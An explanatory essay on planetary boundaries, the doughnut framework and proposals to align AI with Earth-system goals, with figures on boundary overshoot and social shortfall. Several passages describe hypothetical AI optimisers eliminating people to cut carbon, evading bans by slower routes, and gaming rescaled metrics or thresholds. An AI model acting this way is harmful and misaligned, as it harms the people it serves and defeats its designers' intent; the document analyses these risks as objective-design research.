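# Planetary boundaries, the doughnut and environmental goals that include people

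## Why put people into an environmental goal?

Planetary boundaries are limits on the large processes that keep the Earth in a state known to support human societies. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009. The nine boundaries include limits on climate change, the disruption of fresh water and the loss of species. Scientists set each boundary on a measurable quantity called a control variable. One control variable for the climate is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which has a boundary of 350 parts per million. The safe operating space is the set of conditions in which every control variable stays within its boundary, and the world is now well outside it. According to Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries*, an online display made with support from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, humanity had crossed seven of the nine boundaries by 2026.

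The doughnut, which the economist Kate Raworth first drew in 2012, adds a second set of limits. Its outer ring, the ecological ceiling, is the planetary boundaries. Its inner ring, the social foundation, is the minimum standards that every person should reach, such as enough food, schooling and electricity. Human activity should stay between the two. In *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, Fanning and Raworth (2025) measure how far the world overshoots the ceiling and falls short of the foundation. Atmospheric carbon dioxide, one measure of overshoot, averaged 416 parts per million in 2021–2022. On the median social indicator, 35 per cent of humanity, around 3 billion people, fell short in 2022.

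Both frameworks began as guides for governments and the public. Some researchers now want to use them to guide the development of AI, and some would have an AI system pursue them directly. "Bring carbon dioxide back to 350 parts per million" is a complete instruction, but it doesn't mention people, so a capable system might carry it out in ways that harm them.

### Objectives, constraints and weights

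An objective is a rule for ranking outcomes, usually by giving each one a number. An optimiser is any system, human or artificial, that searches for the action with the best number. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and "the machine does the rest" (Russell 2022, *If We Succeed*). The same pattern appears outside AI. Control engineers minimise cost functions, economists maximise welfare, and Russell's notion of an agent includes corporations, nations and thermostats. Most of the flaws in a badly written environmental goal would therefore still be flaws if a ministry pursued it, although a ministry has officials who would notice that an instruction had become absurd.

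A constraint is a condition that an acceptable action must satisfy, whatever it scores otherwise. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, write the general problem as

minimise *f*(*x*) subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ *ε*

where *x* is the choice, *f* the objective, *g* the restricted quantity and *ε* the permitted level. A common shortcut drops the level and adds the restricted quantity to the objective:

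minimise *f*(*x*) + *c* · *g*(*x*)

Here *c* is a trade-off weight, a number for how much of one good is worth giving up for a unit of another.

Suppose a planner can choose between two energy systems. One costs 100 and emits 12 units of carbon, and the other costs 130 and emits 9. If emissions are limited to 10 units, only the cleaner system is acceptable, however much cheaper the other is. The planner could instead multiply emissions by a weight, add the result to the cost, and pick the system with the lower total. With a weight of 5, the totals are 160 and 175, so the planner picks the dirtier system. With a weight of 15, they are 280 and 265, so the planner picks the cleaner one. The choice changes at a weight of 10, which depends on the costs and emissions of the two systems and not on any carbon limit.

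Ramirez and colleagues argue that, in training neural networks, a weight sets the rate at which one goal is traded for another but not the level each goal reaches. In one of their examples, a network had to shed at least half of its parameters, and it took seven training runs to find a weight that came within a percentage point of the target. Their argument about accountability is also important for environmental policy. Anyone who relaxes a constraint has to change a stated number, which others can see and contest, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. They think a weight may be the better choice when a quantity is a preference rather than a requirement.

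### The structural conflict

The simplest account of human pressure on nature is the equation *I* = *P* × *A* × *T*, or impact equals population times affluence times technology. Meadows (1995) explained it to newspaper readers as the number of people, times the amount of stuff each person uses, times the pollution or waste from each piece.

The physicist John Holdren and the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote the IPAT equation in reply to the biologist Barry Commoner, who had argued since 1969 that faulty technology accounted for some 95 per cent of the environmental crisis and that population and affluence had little to do with it. In *A Brief History of “IPAT”*, a combative account of the dispute, Holdren (1993) explains that they wanted to show that population, affluence and technology all matter and multiply one another, so that a dirtier technology does more harm in a populous, rich society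 than in a small, poor one.

If 8 billion people each consume 10 units a year, and each unit does half a unit of damage, the pressure is 40 billion. Halving any one of the damage per unit, the consumption per person or the number of people would bring it to 20 billion. An agent told only to minimise pressure, as the formula defines it, has no reason to prefer one of these options to another, except that one may be easier. It could reduce the pressure to zero by eliminating people, or by eliminating consumption, which would starve them because consumption includes food. Only a technology that does no damage would reach zero and leave people alive, and that is presumably the hardest of the three to bring about.

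An agent with the goal of reducing environmental damage has a structural conflict with people. Human activity is the main cause of that damage, so people themselves become something to reduce.

Ehrlich and Holdren warned from the start that the factors are not independent. A change in population alters consumption and technology, so nobody can work out the effect of fewer people by holding the other two fixed. This is a good reason to distrust the formula as a forecast, but it does not resolve the conflict, because the product is zero at zero population whatever the values of the other two factors.

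A better objection is that people do not always harm nature. *Towards Peace with Nature*, the United Nations Development Programme's preview of its 2026 Human Development Report, points to communities that have protected and restored the land they live on, and holds that human development "is not at odds with sustainability". In the formula, the damage per unit is negative in such places, so an agent minimising pressure would want more people there. The conflict therefore depends on how economies work and is not a mathematical necessity, but it does exist in most of the world at present. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, a 2023 Earth Commission assessment, attributes the changes in the Earth system mostly to social and economic systems that run on unsustainable extraction and consumption.

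Countries also contribute very unequally to the damage. Fanning and Raworth calculate that the richest 20 per cent of countries, with 15 per cent of the world's people, cause more than 40 per cent of annual overshoot. A country's population is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. This might change whom a pressure-minimiser targeted first, but it would not remove the incentive.

Russell has used the climate to make the same point. In a BBC radio interview, which Wells reports in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, Russell imagined a very intelligent system with the task of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level. The system works out that the easiest way is to get rid of human beings. If it is forbidden to kill anyone, it may persuade people to have fewer children, which leads to the same result more slowly. This thought experiment adds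 a second step to the arithmetic. Banning one way of reducing the population leaves a smaller population just as useful for the goal, and a capable agent can look for a method that the ban does not cover.

### Three ways to bring people in

The obvious remedy is a human-inclusive goal, one whose definition refers to human needs, harm or flourishing. Such a goal can include people as the beneficiaries of its limits, as the holders of a guaranteed minimum, or as a term in the score, and each gives an optimiser a very different objective.

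Planetary boundaries are meant to benefit people, but their control variables don't measure human welfare. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes the boundaries as estimates of the level of environmental change that minimises risks to humanity's survival. Researchers use the Holocene, the stable period of the past 12,000 years, as their reference because, according to *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, it is the only state of the planet that we have evidence can support the world as we know it. Yet an agent could bring carbon dioxide down to the boundary of 350 parts per million by removing the people the boundary was chosen to protect.

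Even without a rogue agent, something that benefits humanity in general may not benefit many individual people. Harrould-Kolieb, a contributor to the discussion in *Integrating the ocean into the Planetary Boundaries framework*, points out that conditions may be safe for humanity as a whole while many individuals suffer, and concludes that justice is needed alongside the boundaries.

The doughnut addresses this by setting a minimum for people's condition. Its social foundation has 21 indicators with available data, and in 2022 the shortfall on them ranged from 9 per cent of people without electricity to 75 per cent who perceived widespread corruption. The minimum is a constraint within the goal, so a plan that reaches 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide by leaving people hungry fails. This means the goal can't be met by cutting consumption to zero. The minimum does less to rule out meeting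 the goal with a smaller population, because most of the indicators are percentages of the people alive.

The third possibility is to put people and nature into one score, as the UN Development Programme (UNDP) does in an experimental index. It multiplies the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, by an adjustment for planetary pressure. UNDP's *Planetary pressures–adjusted Human Development Index (PHDI)* bases this adjustment on carbon dioxide emissions per person and material footprint per person, meaning the raw materials behind what a country consumes. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex PHDI Table*, Iceland ranks first on the ordinary index for 2023, with 0.972. Its 10.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person give a sub-index of 0.869, and its 32.2 tonnes of materials give one of 0.643. Multiplying 0.972 by their average, 0.756, gives an adjusted score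 of 0.735, and Iceland falls 40 places in the ranking.

This calculation trades human development against environmental pressures without setting a limit on either pressure. The table doesn't list the rates of exchange, but they can be worked out. At Iceland's position, a 1 per cent rise in human development makes up for roughly 1.35 extra tonnes of materials per person, or for about 1.1 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. Nobody seems to have argued that these rates are right. They follow from the decision to average the two pressures equally and from the scale on which UNDP measures each.

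The scale can also change. In an earlier UNDP example, Iceland had a larger material footprint than in the newer figures, 34.8 tonnes, but a better sub-index, 0.772, because the statisticians then measured footprints against a maximum of 152.58 tonnes. The newer figures imply a maximum of about 90. If an optimiser had cut Iceland's use of materials over those years, its score for materials would still have fallen.

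The anthropologist Jason Hickel supports the effort but objects to the result. In *The limits of the UN's Planetary pressure-adjusted HDI*, he notes that Ireland and Switzerland topped the first edition in 2020, with scores of 0.83, and concludes that the index is little help in judging sustainability. This is to be expected of an index calculated by multiplication, since a country can offset heavy use of the planet with high development. But UNDP offers the index as an incentive for countries to change course, and never meant it as an instruction for a machine.

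### Earth alignment

The link to AI is recent. In a March 2025 opinion piece, *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues proposed a principle to guide AI towards planetary stability. KTH, the Swedish university where one co-author works, traces the article to a closed online workshop that the US National Academy of Sciences, Nobel Prize Outreach and Microsoft convened. Its notice, *“Earth aligned” AI development contribute to planetary stability* (2025), also lists Microsoft's head of sustainability among the co-authors.

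Owen Gaffney, co-founder of the Exponential Roadmap Initiative, is concerned about the electricity that data centres use, but he said he was more troubled that companies are building AI into the same economic systems that have driven up emissions for a century or more (*ERI co-founder Owen Gaffney’s new article calls for “Earth Alignment”*, 2025). Efficiency may not help if cheaper activity leads to more of it. *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) gives self-driving cars as an example. Automation cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by an average of 21 per cent, yet by one estimate autonomous electric cars emit about 8 per cent more than ordinary electric ones once manufacturing, extra travel and new infrastructure are counted.

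Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* sets out three criteria that the development and use of AI must meet under the principle:

- It should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it.
- It should give people fair access to AI tools for sustainability, especially in low-income regions, and prevent the concentration of power.
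- It should foster social cohesion and trust, and give people reliable information for looking after the planet.

Two of the three are mainly about people, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the principle's stated aim as "planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". Earth alignment therefore includes people, but it is not an objective in the sense explained above, because it has no formula for an agent to maximise and no level at which "social cohesion" counts as achieved. Gaffney and colleagues address governments, international organisations, companies and investors. They ask regulators to label AI systems that clearly threaten the Earth's stability as high or unacceptable risk, and companies to report their environmental and social effects. A firm could do everything they ask without changing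 any model's objective.

Others apply environmental goals more directly to AI. Pérez-Ortiz, who cites surveys in which only 16 to 26 per cent of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life or the environment, wants engineers to treat ecological limits as primary design constraints. She also holds that planetary problems have contested, shifting objectives and no well-defined optimum, which is a reason to hesitate before giving a machine a fixed goal. O'Neill and colleagues propose the doughnut as the measure of Earth alignment. They also consider an AI tasked with getting humanity into the doughnut, which turns a guide for people who build AI into an instruction to the AI.

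Capable agents often engage in specification gaming: they score well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which virtually any objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, whether people wrote the objective by hand or a system learned it from data. The paper's remedy is to limit what the agent can do. A carbon dioxide target and the doughnut both score outcomes. If those conditions hold, adding more targets, including ones for people's wellbeing, will not be enough to prevent catastrophe.

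The list is still useful despite that result. Unlike a goal about nature alone, a goal that includes a minimum for everyone rules out starving people to save the climate. But somebody has to choose how high to set each minimum, how to weigh one good against another, and which instrument or survey to use to check whether the world has met the target. An optimiser could exploit any of these choices. It is unclear whether including people in the goal removes the conflict between people and nature or moves it into the thresholds, weights and measurements.

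## How are planetary boundaries set, and where do people enter?

Johan Rockström and his colleagues began their work on planetary boundaries with a question about people: which conditions on Earth must humanity respect to avoid the risk of catastrophic environmental change? Their paper, *Planetary Boundaries: Exploring the Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (2009), named nine processes and set numerical limits for seven. They had no number yet for chemical pollution or for aerosols, the fine particles that make air hazy, and they called their other limits "rough, first estimates only". They estimated that humanity had already crossed three of the limits, those for climate change, the loss of species and the nitrogen cycle.

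Will Steffen and colleagues revised the framework in 2015 and counted four boundaries crossed. They also ranked climate and the condition of the living world above the rest, because a large and lasting breach of either could push the Earth into a new state by itself. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues raised the count to six in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (2023). The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's yearly *Planetary Health Check* added ocean acidity as the seventh in 2025, and its latest edition (2026) again finds seven of the nine crossed.

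Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* reports that the assessment places four of the crossed boundaries in the high-risk zone: climate, the living world, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, and synthetic substances. The other three, land, fresh water and ocean acidity, are in a zone of increasing risk. Only ozone and aerosols are still within their global limits.

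### The nine processes and their thirteen numbers

Each process has one or two control variables, thirteen in all. The boundaries and 2025 values below come from *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 values come from *A Living Planet* (Globaia, 2026), an online display that appeared shortly before the 2026 report.

| Process | Control variable | Boundary | 2025 | 2026 |
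|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | at most 350 | 423 | 426 |
| | Extra heat trapped by human activity (radiative forcing), watts per square metre | at most 1 | 2.97 | 3.1 |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species per year | at most 10 | 100–1,000 | 100 |
| | Plant growth taken by people, % of pre-industrial growth | at most 10 | 30 | 21 |
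| Land-system change | Forest remaining, % of original cover | at least 75 | 59 | 64 |
| Freshwater change | Land where people have disturbed river flow, % | at most 12.9 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| | Land where people have disturbed soil moisture, % | at most 12.4 | 22 | 22 |
| Nutrient flows | Mined phosphorus spread on cropland, million tonnes a year | at most 6.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| | Nitrogen fixed for farming, million tonnes a year | at most 62 | 165 | 165 |
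| Ocean acidification | Saturation of surface water with aragonite, a shell-building mineral | at least 2.86 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Aerosol loading | Difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres (optical depth) | at most 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.06 |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere, Dobson units | at least 277 | 285.7 | 286 |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing, % | 0 | crossed, no figure | crossed, no figure |

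Some of the changes between the last two columns are too big to be real. The world did not regrow 5 per cent of its original forest in a year, nor did people cut the plant growth they take by almost a third. According to *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord*, a summary in the Swedish trade magazine Miljö & Utveckling, the published 2026 report puts the share of plant growth that people take at about a quarter, which differs from both columns. Globaia warns users of its charts that each edition rescales the readings to its own definitions, so revised science can change a reading even if the planet has not changed. Such revisions are ordinary in science, but an agent rewarded for the forest figure would have gained five points without doing anything.

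The variables also differ in how closely they track the harm people worry about. The variable for synthetic chemicals depends on whether a substance has been adequately tested, so a chemical that fails its test but is sold anyway doesn't count against the limit. The aerosol variable is the difference in aerosol levels between the northern and southern hemispheres, so it would fall if the southern one became more polluted, as well as if the northern one became cleaner. It can also hide regional problems. In Globaia's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), South Asia has a reading of 0.32 on a separate regional measure, above the proposed limit of 0.25, and the haze there is weakening the monsoon rains that farmers depend on.

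Ozone is the encouraging case, but it is an odd precedent for using a boundary as a target. In 1987, more than twenty years before anyone proposed an ozone boundary, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer later stopped thinning. The protocol worked by restricting named substances, without requiring governments to keep stratospheric ozone above 277 Dobson units.

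### How the climate boundary came to be 350

For each process, Rockström and colleagues looked for a quantity that was comprehensive and measurable. For the climate, they chose carbon dioxide and radiative forcing. Carbon dioxide is easy to measure and the main heat-trapping gas. Radiative forcing also covers the other gases and the cooling effect of haze.

The planetary boundaries framework uses the range within which the Earth varied during the Holocene as its reference for "a desirable planetary state", because people have arranged their economies and technologies around the steady conditions of that period.

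The next step was to estimate where danger begins. A threshold is a point at which a system shifts abruptly, and the climate shift they most wanted to avoid was the loss of the large polar ice sheets. Evidence from the past 65 million years suggests that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million, plus or minus 100. If ice sheets formed as the concentration fell through that range, they may vanish as it rises again, though not necessarily at the same concentration at which they formed. The range from 350 to 550 parts per million became the zone of uncertainty, with the risk growing towards the top.

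Finally, the authors put the boundary at the cautious end of the zone:

450 − 100 = 350 parts per million

Estimates of future warming supported the choice. Climate models of the time gave about 3°C of eventual warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, but they counted only feedbacks that act quickly, such as changes in clouds and sea ice. With slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets, the estimate rose to about 6°C. A standard approximation turns these figures into the warming at any concentration *C*:

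warming = *S* × log₂(*C* / 280)

Here *S* is the warming per doubling, and 280 parts per million is the pre-industrial concentration. At 350 parts per million, the formula gives 1.0°C with the fast feedbacks alone and 1.9°C with the slow ones included. At 450, it gives 2.1°C and 4.1°C. A limit of 350 would keep warming just below 2°C even on the higher estimate, and the authors expected it to satisfy the 2°C limit that governments were then converging on. They could also point to changes already under way at 387 parts per million, including a rapid retreat of Arctic summer sea ice.

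Someone willing to accept more risk could have read the same evidence and drawn the line at 450 parts per million, the middle of the zone. Today's 426 would then be inside the safe operating space. No measurement settles which of the two lines is right. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that finding a safe distance from danger involves "normative judgments of how societies choose to deal with risk and uncertainty". Who decides on behalf of societies is itself a political dispute. The researchers did leave out judgments about what politicians would find realistic, which had gone into the 2°C limit.

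A more recent proposal sets limits at the edge of the Holocene range, without estimating where danger begins. Globaia describes a November 2026 study by Su, Rockström and colleagues that suggests such limits for the world's frozen regions, a possible tenth boundary. Sea ice, for instance, should cover at least 19.8 million square kilometres, and in 2024 it covered 16.5 million. This method is simpler and easier to repeat, but it counts a departure from the Holocene range as a breach even if nothing dangerous lies just beyond it. The Holocene figures for sea ice and snow also come from a climate model's simulation of 700 years, because there are no direct measurements from that time.

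### The lines have moved

Every revision has kept the carbon dioxide boundary at 350 parts per million, but the upper end of the zone above it has been lowered from 550 to 450. At 426 parts per million, the world is 38 per cent of the way through the old zone and 76 per cent of the way through the new one.

Ocean acidification is a more striking example. In 2009 the boundary was a minimum aragonite saturation of 2.75, which is 80 per cent of the estimated pre-industrial level of 3.44. The 2009 paper called the 80 per cent a "subjective value", meant to keep polar waters from becoming corrosive to shells and to leave most corals with adequate conditions. In the 2025 edition the boundary is 2.86, and 2.75 is now the line where high risk begins. The water became more acidic in the meantime, with saturation falling from 2.9 to 2.84. Under the 2009 limit, however, the ocean would still be within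 its boundary, and the world would have crossed six boundaries instead of seven.

For other processes the scientists replaced the control variable itself. The land boundary used to cap cropland at 15 per cent of ice-free land. That measure missed forests cleared for cattle, since pasture isn't cropland, but the present variable counts the forest. The freshwater boundary changed from a global total of 4,000 cubic kilometres a year to the share of land where people have disturbed the natural flow. Richardson and colleagues proposed measuring the share of plant growth that people take, reasoning that plant growth drives the workings of the living world. These changes look like improvements, but an agent still using the 2009 numbers would now be pursuing superseded limits for land, water, nitrogen, phosphorus and the ocean.

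The numbers are hard to treat as final because Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption that all the others hold. Seven have now been crossed, so some of the boundaries may be too lenient. The carbon dioxide limit also relied on carbon dioxide alone being a fair stand-in for the total warming effect. This was reasonable in 2009 because the cooling effect of haze roughly cancelled the warming effect of methane and the other gases. Rockström and colleagues warned that this could change and that the limit would then need adjusting. The two climate variables now indicate different levels of risk. Carbon dioxide is still below its high-risk line of 450, while radiative forcing, at 3.1, is more than twice its high-risk line of 1.5.

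### People as the cause of pressure

People enter the framework by choosing the Holocene as the reference state and judging how much risk is tolerable. Human health and ethics are also among the reasons for particular limits. The 2009 paper cites the effects of ultraviolet light on human health as a concern and describes the massive loss of species as "unacceptable for ethical reasons".

Seven of the thirteen control variables refer to people, all as a source of pressure, and none of the thirteen measures how people fare. Radiative forcing measures the heat trapped by human activity. The two nutrient variables measure what farmers apply or what manufacturers fix for them, and the two freshwater variables measure human disturbance. The remaining two measure the plants people take and the untested chemicals they release.

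A planet without people would therefore eventually satisfy all nine boundaries. It would meet several almost at once, since nobody would be spreading fertiliser, harvesting crops or releasing new chemicals. Forests would take decades to grow back and carbon dioxide would take centuries or longer to fall, so the climate boundary would probably be the last to be met. Extinct species would not return, but the boundary concerns the extinction rate, which would drop. The planet might also stay within the boundaries for a long time, since Rockström and colleagues, in making their case for the Holocene, observe that it could last for thousands of years more without human pressures.

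Nothing in the nine planetary boundaries requires that any people exist. The scientists who proposed them can hardly be blamed for this, since they said that their approach "does not offer a roadmap for sustainable development" and wanted to mark out a space within which people could choose among many ways of living. The Earth Commission's stricter limits, however, count harm to people directly.

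The Holocene is also weaker evidence about human needs than it may appear, because the Earth held fewer than a billion people for nearly all of that period. Its history shows that a steady climate suited farmers and city-dwellers, but not that 8 billion people can eat if farming cuts its use of fixed nitrogen by more than 60 per cent, from the present 165 million tonnes a year to 62 million. Not all researchers sympathetic to the framework expect a return to Holocene conditions. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* describes the hope of a stable state that is warmer than the Holocene and has a biosphere dominated by humans.

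### Do the thresholds exist?

The longest-running scientific dispute about the boundaries is over what happens when the world crosses one. In 2012 Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist, of the Breakthrough Institute in California, argued in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* that six of the nine processes have no global threshold: land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, fresh water, aerosols and chemical pollution. Apart from their effects on the climate, they argued, these processes cause harm locally or regionally, and they saw little evidence that exceeding the proposed limits would leave people materially worse off overall. Fertiliser pollutes rivers but also helps feed people, and the right balance for a region with exhausted soil may be wrong for one that already has too much nitrogen.

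The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their argument suggests. The 2009 paper already described a global threshold as unlikely for land and unknown for nitrogen, and it expected thresholds for biodiversity at local and regional scales. The ozone hole over Antarctica is a textbook threshold, but the paper set its ozone boundary outside the polar regions, where it reported no clear threshold. Its summary table nevertheless describes the ozone threshold as "well established".

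The authors dispute that a boundary needs a threshold. In their account, land, water and living things are slow variables, which change gradually and help the planet absorb shocks. Damage in enough separate places adds up to a global concern, and it can push another process, above all the climate, closer to a real threshold. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues partly answered the regional objection by adding regional limits for several processes.

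This matters for anyone who wants to use a boundary as a target. If an ice sheet collapses beyond a certain concentration of carbon dioxide, a firm limit below that concentration makes sense. If damage rises smoothly, crossing the limit makes things only slightly worse. Suppose an agent must keep forest cover at 75 per cent or above. Raising it from 59 to 74 per cent would do a lot of good but still leave the agent in breach, while one more percentage point would bring it into compliance. Above 75 per cent, the agent would be free to clear forest down to that level.

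Barry Brook and colleagues gave the smooth slope a theoretical basis in 2013, in *Does the Terrestrial Biosphere Have Planetary Tipping Points?* They accepted that a lake or a savannah can tip. But they argued that the whole living world on land could tip only if its regions responded to the same pressure in much the same way, or if change in one continent spread strongly to the others. They found neither likely. If 1,000 regions had tipping points spread evenly between 0 and 100 units of pressure, each extra unit would tip ten more regions, so the global total would rise in a straight line even though each region changed suddenly.

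The scientists behind the framework have a good answer, which is that the regions are connected through the air. Sakschewski and colleagues estimate that land and ocean have absorbed more than half of human greenhouse gas emissions over the past 150 years, and they see signs that this capacity is weakening. According to Miljö & Utveckling, the 2026 assessment adds that carbon uptake on land has been roughly flat since about 2000, excluding emissions from clearing land. Forest lost in Brazil thus affects the climate in Siberia. This is a strong reason to protect forests but weaker support for setting the boundary at 75 per cent, because the danger comes from the climate's thresholds, and how much forest is enough depends on how much carbon people emit. *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene* reflects the current debate fairly well. It treats climate tipping points as beyond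 dispute and a tipping point for global biodiversity as long debated.

The sharpest criticism came from José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm in a 2018 article subtitled *Implausible Science, Pernicious Policies*. They found the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity too vague to test, and they feared that people would treat a safe limit on losses as permission for losses up to that limit. For example, if there are 8 million species on Earth, the boundary of 10 extinctions per million species a year allows about 80 extinctions every year, indefinitely, regardless of which species they are or where they lived.

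Rockström and colleagues replied in the same journal that the critics had confused boundaries with tipping points, and that the framework does not assume a global threshold for every process. Montoya and his co-authors responded by asking why anyone should call it a planetary boundary if it is neither planetary nor a defined boundary. Rockström's reply does answer the charge that the framework depends on a global tipping point for biodiversity. It does much less to answer the objection that a boundary permits extinctions below it. A conservation agency can treat 10 as a warning and keep protecting species below that level, because its staff care about species. An optimiser with the boundary as a constraint would treat 9 extinctions and none as equally acceptable, and would allow the 9 if that made another target easier to reach.

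## How do the doughnut and the "safe and just" limits bring people in?

A planet without people could satisfy all nine planetary boundaries, and researchers have tried to remedy this in two ways. Kate Raworth's doughnut leaves the boundaries roughly as they are and adds a list of things every person should have. The Earth Commission, an international team of natural and social scientists that Johan Rockström co-founded in 2019, tightens the environmental limits themselves wherever people would suffer serious harm before the planet became unstable.

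### The social foundation

Raworth drew the first doughnut at the charity Oxfam, ahead of the 2012 United Nations conference on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro. Oxfam's discussion paper *A Safe and Just Space for Humanity* introduced it and argued that getting everyone into the space between the rings would require sharing resources much more fairly and using them much more efficiently. The paper's social list came from the priorities that governments had submitted to the conference. *A Doughnut for the Anthropocene* (Raworth, 2017) replaced that list with twelve dimensions drawn from the Sustainable Development Goals, which every UN member state had adopted in 2015.

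The doughnut's current twelve social dimensions are food, health, education, income and work, water, energy, connectivity, housing, equality, social cohesion, political voice, and peace and justice. Fanning and Raworth use 22 indicators to measure these dimensions and another 13 to measure the nine planetary boundaries. One of the 22, for racial inequality, has no data because nobody tracks it worldwide.

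For nearly all the social indicators, shortfall is the percentage of people below a minimum standard. If 8 people in 100 have no electricity, the shortfall on electricity is 8 per cent. Fanning and Raworth prefer such percentages to averages to keep attention on the worst-off. In a town where half the people eat 3,000 calories a day and half eat 1,500, the average of 2,250 looks adequate, but half the town is hungry. For several of the indicators, a whole country either meets the standard or falls short, so everyone in a country with 5 or more homicides per 100,000 people is counted as falling short, including those who live in safe areas.

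The share of people who fall short depends heavily on where the minimum is set. In the 2017 version, Raworth set the income line at $3.10 a day because she considered the better-known line of $1.90 too low for a life of dignity, and 29 per cent of the world fell below it. The 2025 version sets the line at half of a country's median household income or at least $15 a day, and 73 per cent fall short. The increase comes from the higher line. Measured by that line, the share has fallen from 85 per cent in 2000. The standard for drinking water also rose. In the 2017 version, 9 per cent of people lacked an "improved" source, such as a public tap or a protected well, while in the 2025 version 37 per cent lack a "safely managed" one.

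Even the more demanding standards are modest. In the 2017 version, a rural household had enough electricity if it could run a floor fan, a mobile phone and two low-energy bulbs for about five hours a day. Fanning and Raworth look for minimums that official bodies already recognise, but acknowledge that some of theirs, including the one for homicide, have no such backing. They also say their choice of indicators is open to debate. Adopting the doughnut as a target therefore means accepting a set of judgments about how much is enough, which Fanning and Raworth expect to keep revising.

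### The ecological ceiling

Overshoot takes more arithmetic, because the environmental indicators come in different units. Fanning and Raworth compare the distance beyond the boundary with the distance between the boundary and a pre-industrial baseline:

overshoot = (current value − boundary) / (boundary − baseline)

Carbon dioxide averaged 416 parts per million in 2021–2022, the boundary is 350 and the baseline is 280. The overshoot is therefore

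(416 − 350) / (350 − 280) = 66 / 70 = 94%

People had used nearly twice the safe allowance of 70 parts per million. An indicator on its boundary scores zero, and one at its pre-industrial level scores −100 per cent. At the 2026 concentration of 426 parts per million, the overshoot would be 109 per cent.

For forest, less is worse, so the calculation uses the area lost. Forests once covered about 64 million square kilometres, and the boundary allows for the loss of a quarter of that, or 16 million. About 26 million have been lost, so the overshoot is a little over 60 per cent.

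These percentages depend on the choice of boundary as well as the condition of the planet. If the carbon dioxide boundary were 450 parts per million, the same concentration of 416 would give −20 per cent. Radiative forcing, the other climate indicator, has an overshoot of 183 per cent in the same atmosphere. Fanning and Raworth warn that the boundaries have different kinds of baseline, so 94 per cent on one indicator is not necessarily as dangerous as 94 per cent on another, which makes it a problem to add the percentages together.

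The ceiling isn't quite the same as the current planetary boundaries either. For ocean acidity, Fanning and Raworth keep to the 2009 limit, and the sea was still 6 per cent inside it in 2021–2022. For chemicals, where the planetary boundaries have no figure for the present state, they chose their own indicator. It limits production of hazardous chemicals to 5 per cent of all the chemicals the world made in 2000, or 60 million tonnes a year. Actual production is 1,964 million tonnes, an overshoot of 3,174 per cent.

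### Two decades of results

The world economy more than doubled between 2000 and 2022. Over the same period, the median shortfall across the social indicators fell from 47 to 35 per cent, and the median overshoot rose from 75 to 96 per cent.

Some social gains were very large. The share of people not using the internet fell from 93 to 37 per cent, and the share living in countries without good coverage of essential health services fell from 79 to 28 per cent. Two indicators got clearly worse. Food insecurity rose from 23 per cent in 2015 to 29 per cent, and the share of people living under autocratic governments rose from 46 to 71 per cent.

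Eliminating every shortfall by 2030, the deadline of the Sustainable Development Goals, would require the median indicator to improve 4.9 times as fast from 2022 as it did from 2000 to 2022. Poverty would have to fall about fifteen times as fast over the same eight years, half of which have now passed.

The median environmental indicator with yearly data was worsening by 3.9 percentage points a year. To reach zero overshoot by 2050, it would have to stop worsening immediately and improve by 6.9 points a year, nearly twice as fast as it had been worsening. For carbon dioxide, the concentration would have to fall by about 2.4 parts per million a year, after rising by about 2.2 a year for two decades. Fanning and Raworth doubt that this is physically possible, because the Earth responds slowly even when emissions stop.

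The medians are useful as headline figures but would make a poor score. Carbon dioxide ranks in the middle of the thirteen environmental indicators for 2021–2022, so the median overshoot of 96 per cent is just the carbon dioxide figure for 2022. Production of hazardous chemicals more than doubled over the period, and it could double again without changing the median.

### Rich and poor countries

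Fanning and Raworth also divide 193 countries into three groups by income per person. To find each group's share of overshoot, they give every person an equal share of the planet's budget for carbon, nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water, species loss and plant growth. They then add up how far people's consumption exceeds that share, including the damage caused by producing imported goods. The overshoot shares below are medians across the indicators for 2017, the only year with data on all six.

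| Group of countries | Income per person (2017 dollars) | Share of people | Share of overshoot | Share of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 20% | over 33,200 | 15% | 44% | 2% |
| Middle 40% | 8,100–33,200 | 43% | 52% | 33% |
| Poorest 40% | under 8,100 | 42% | 4% | 63% |

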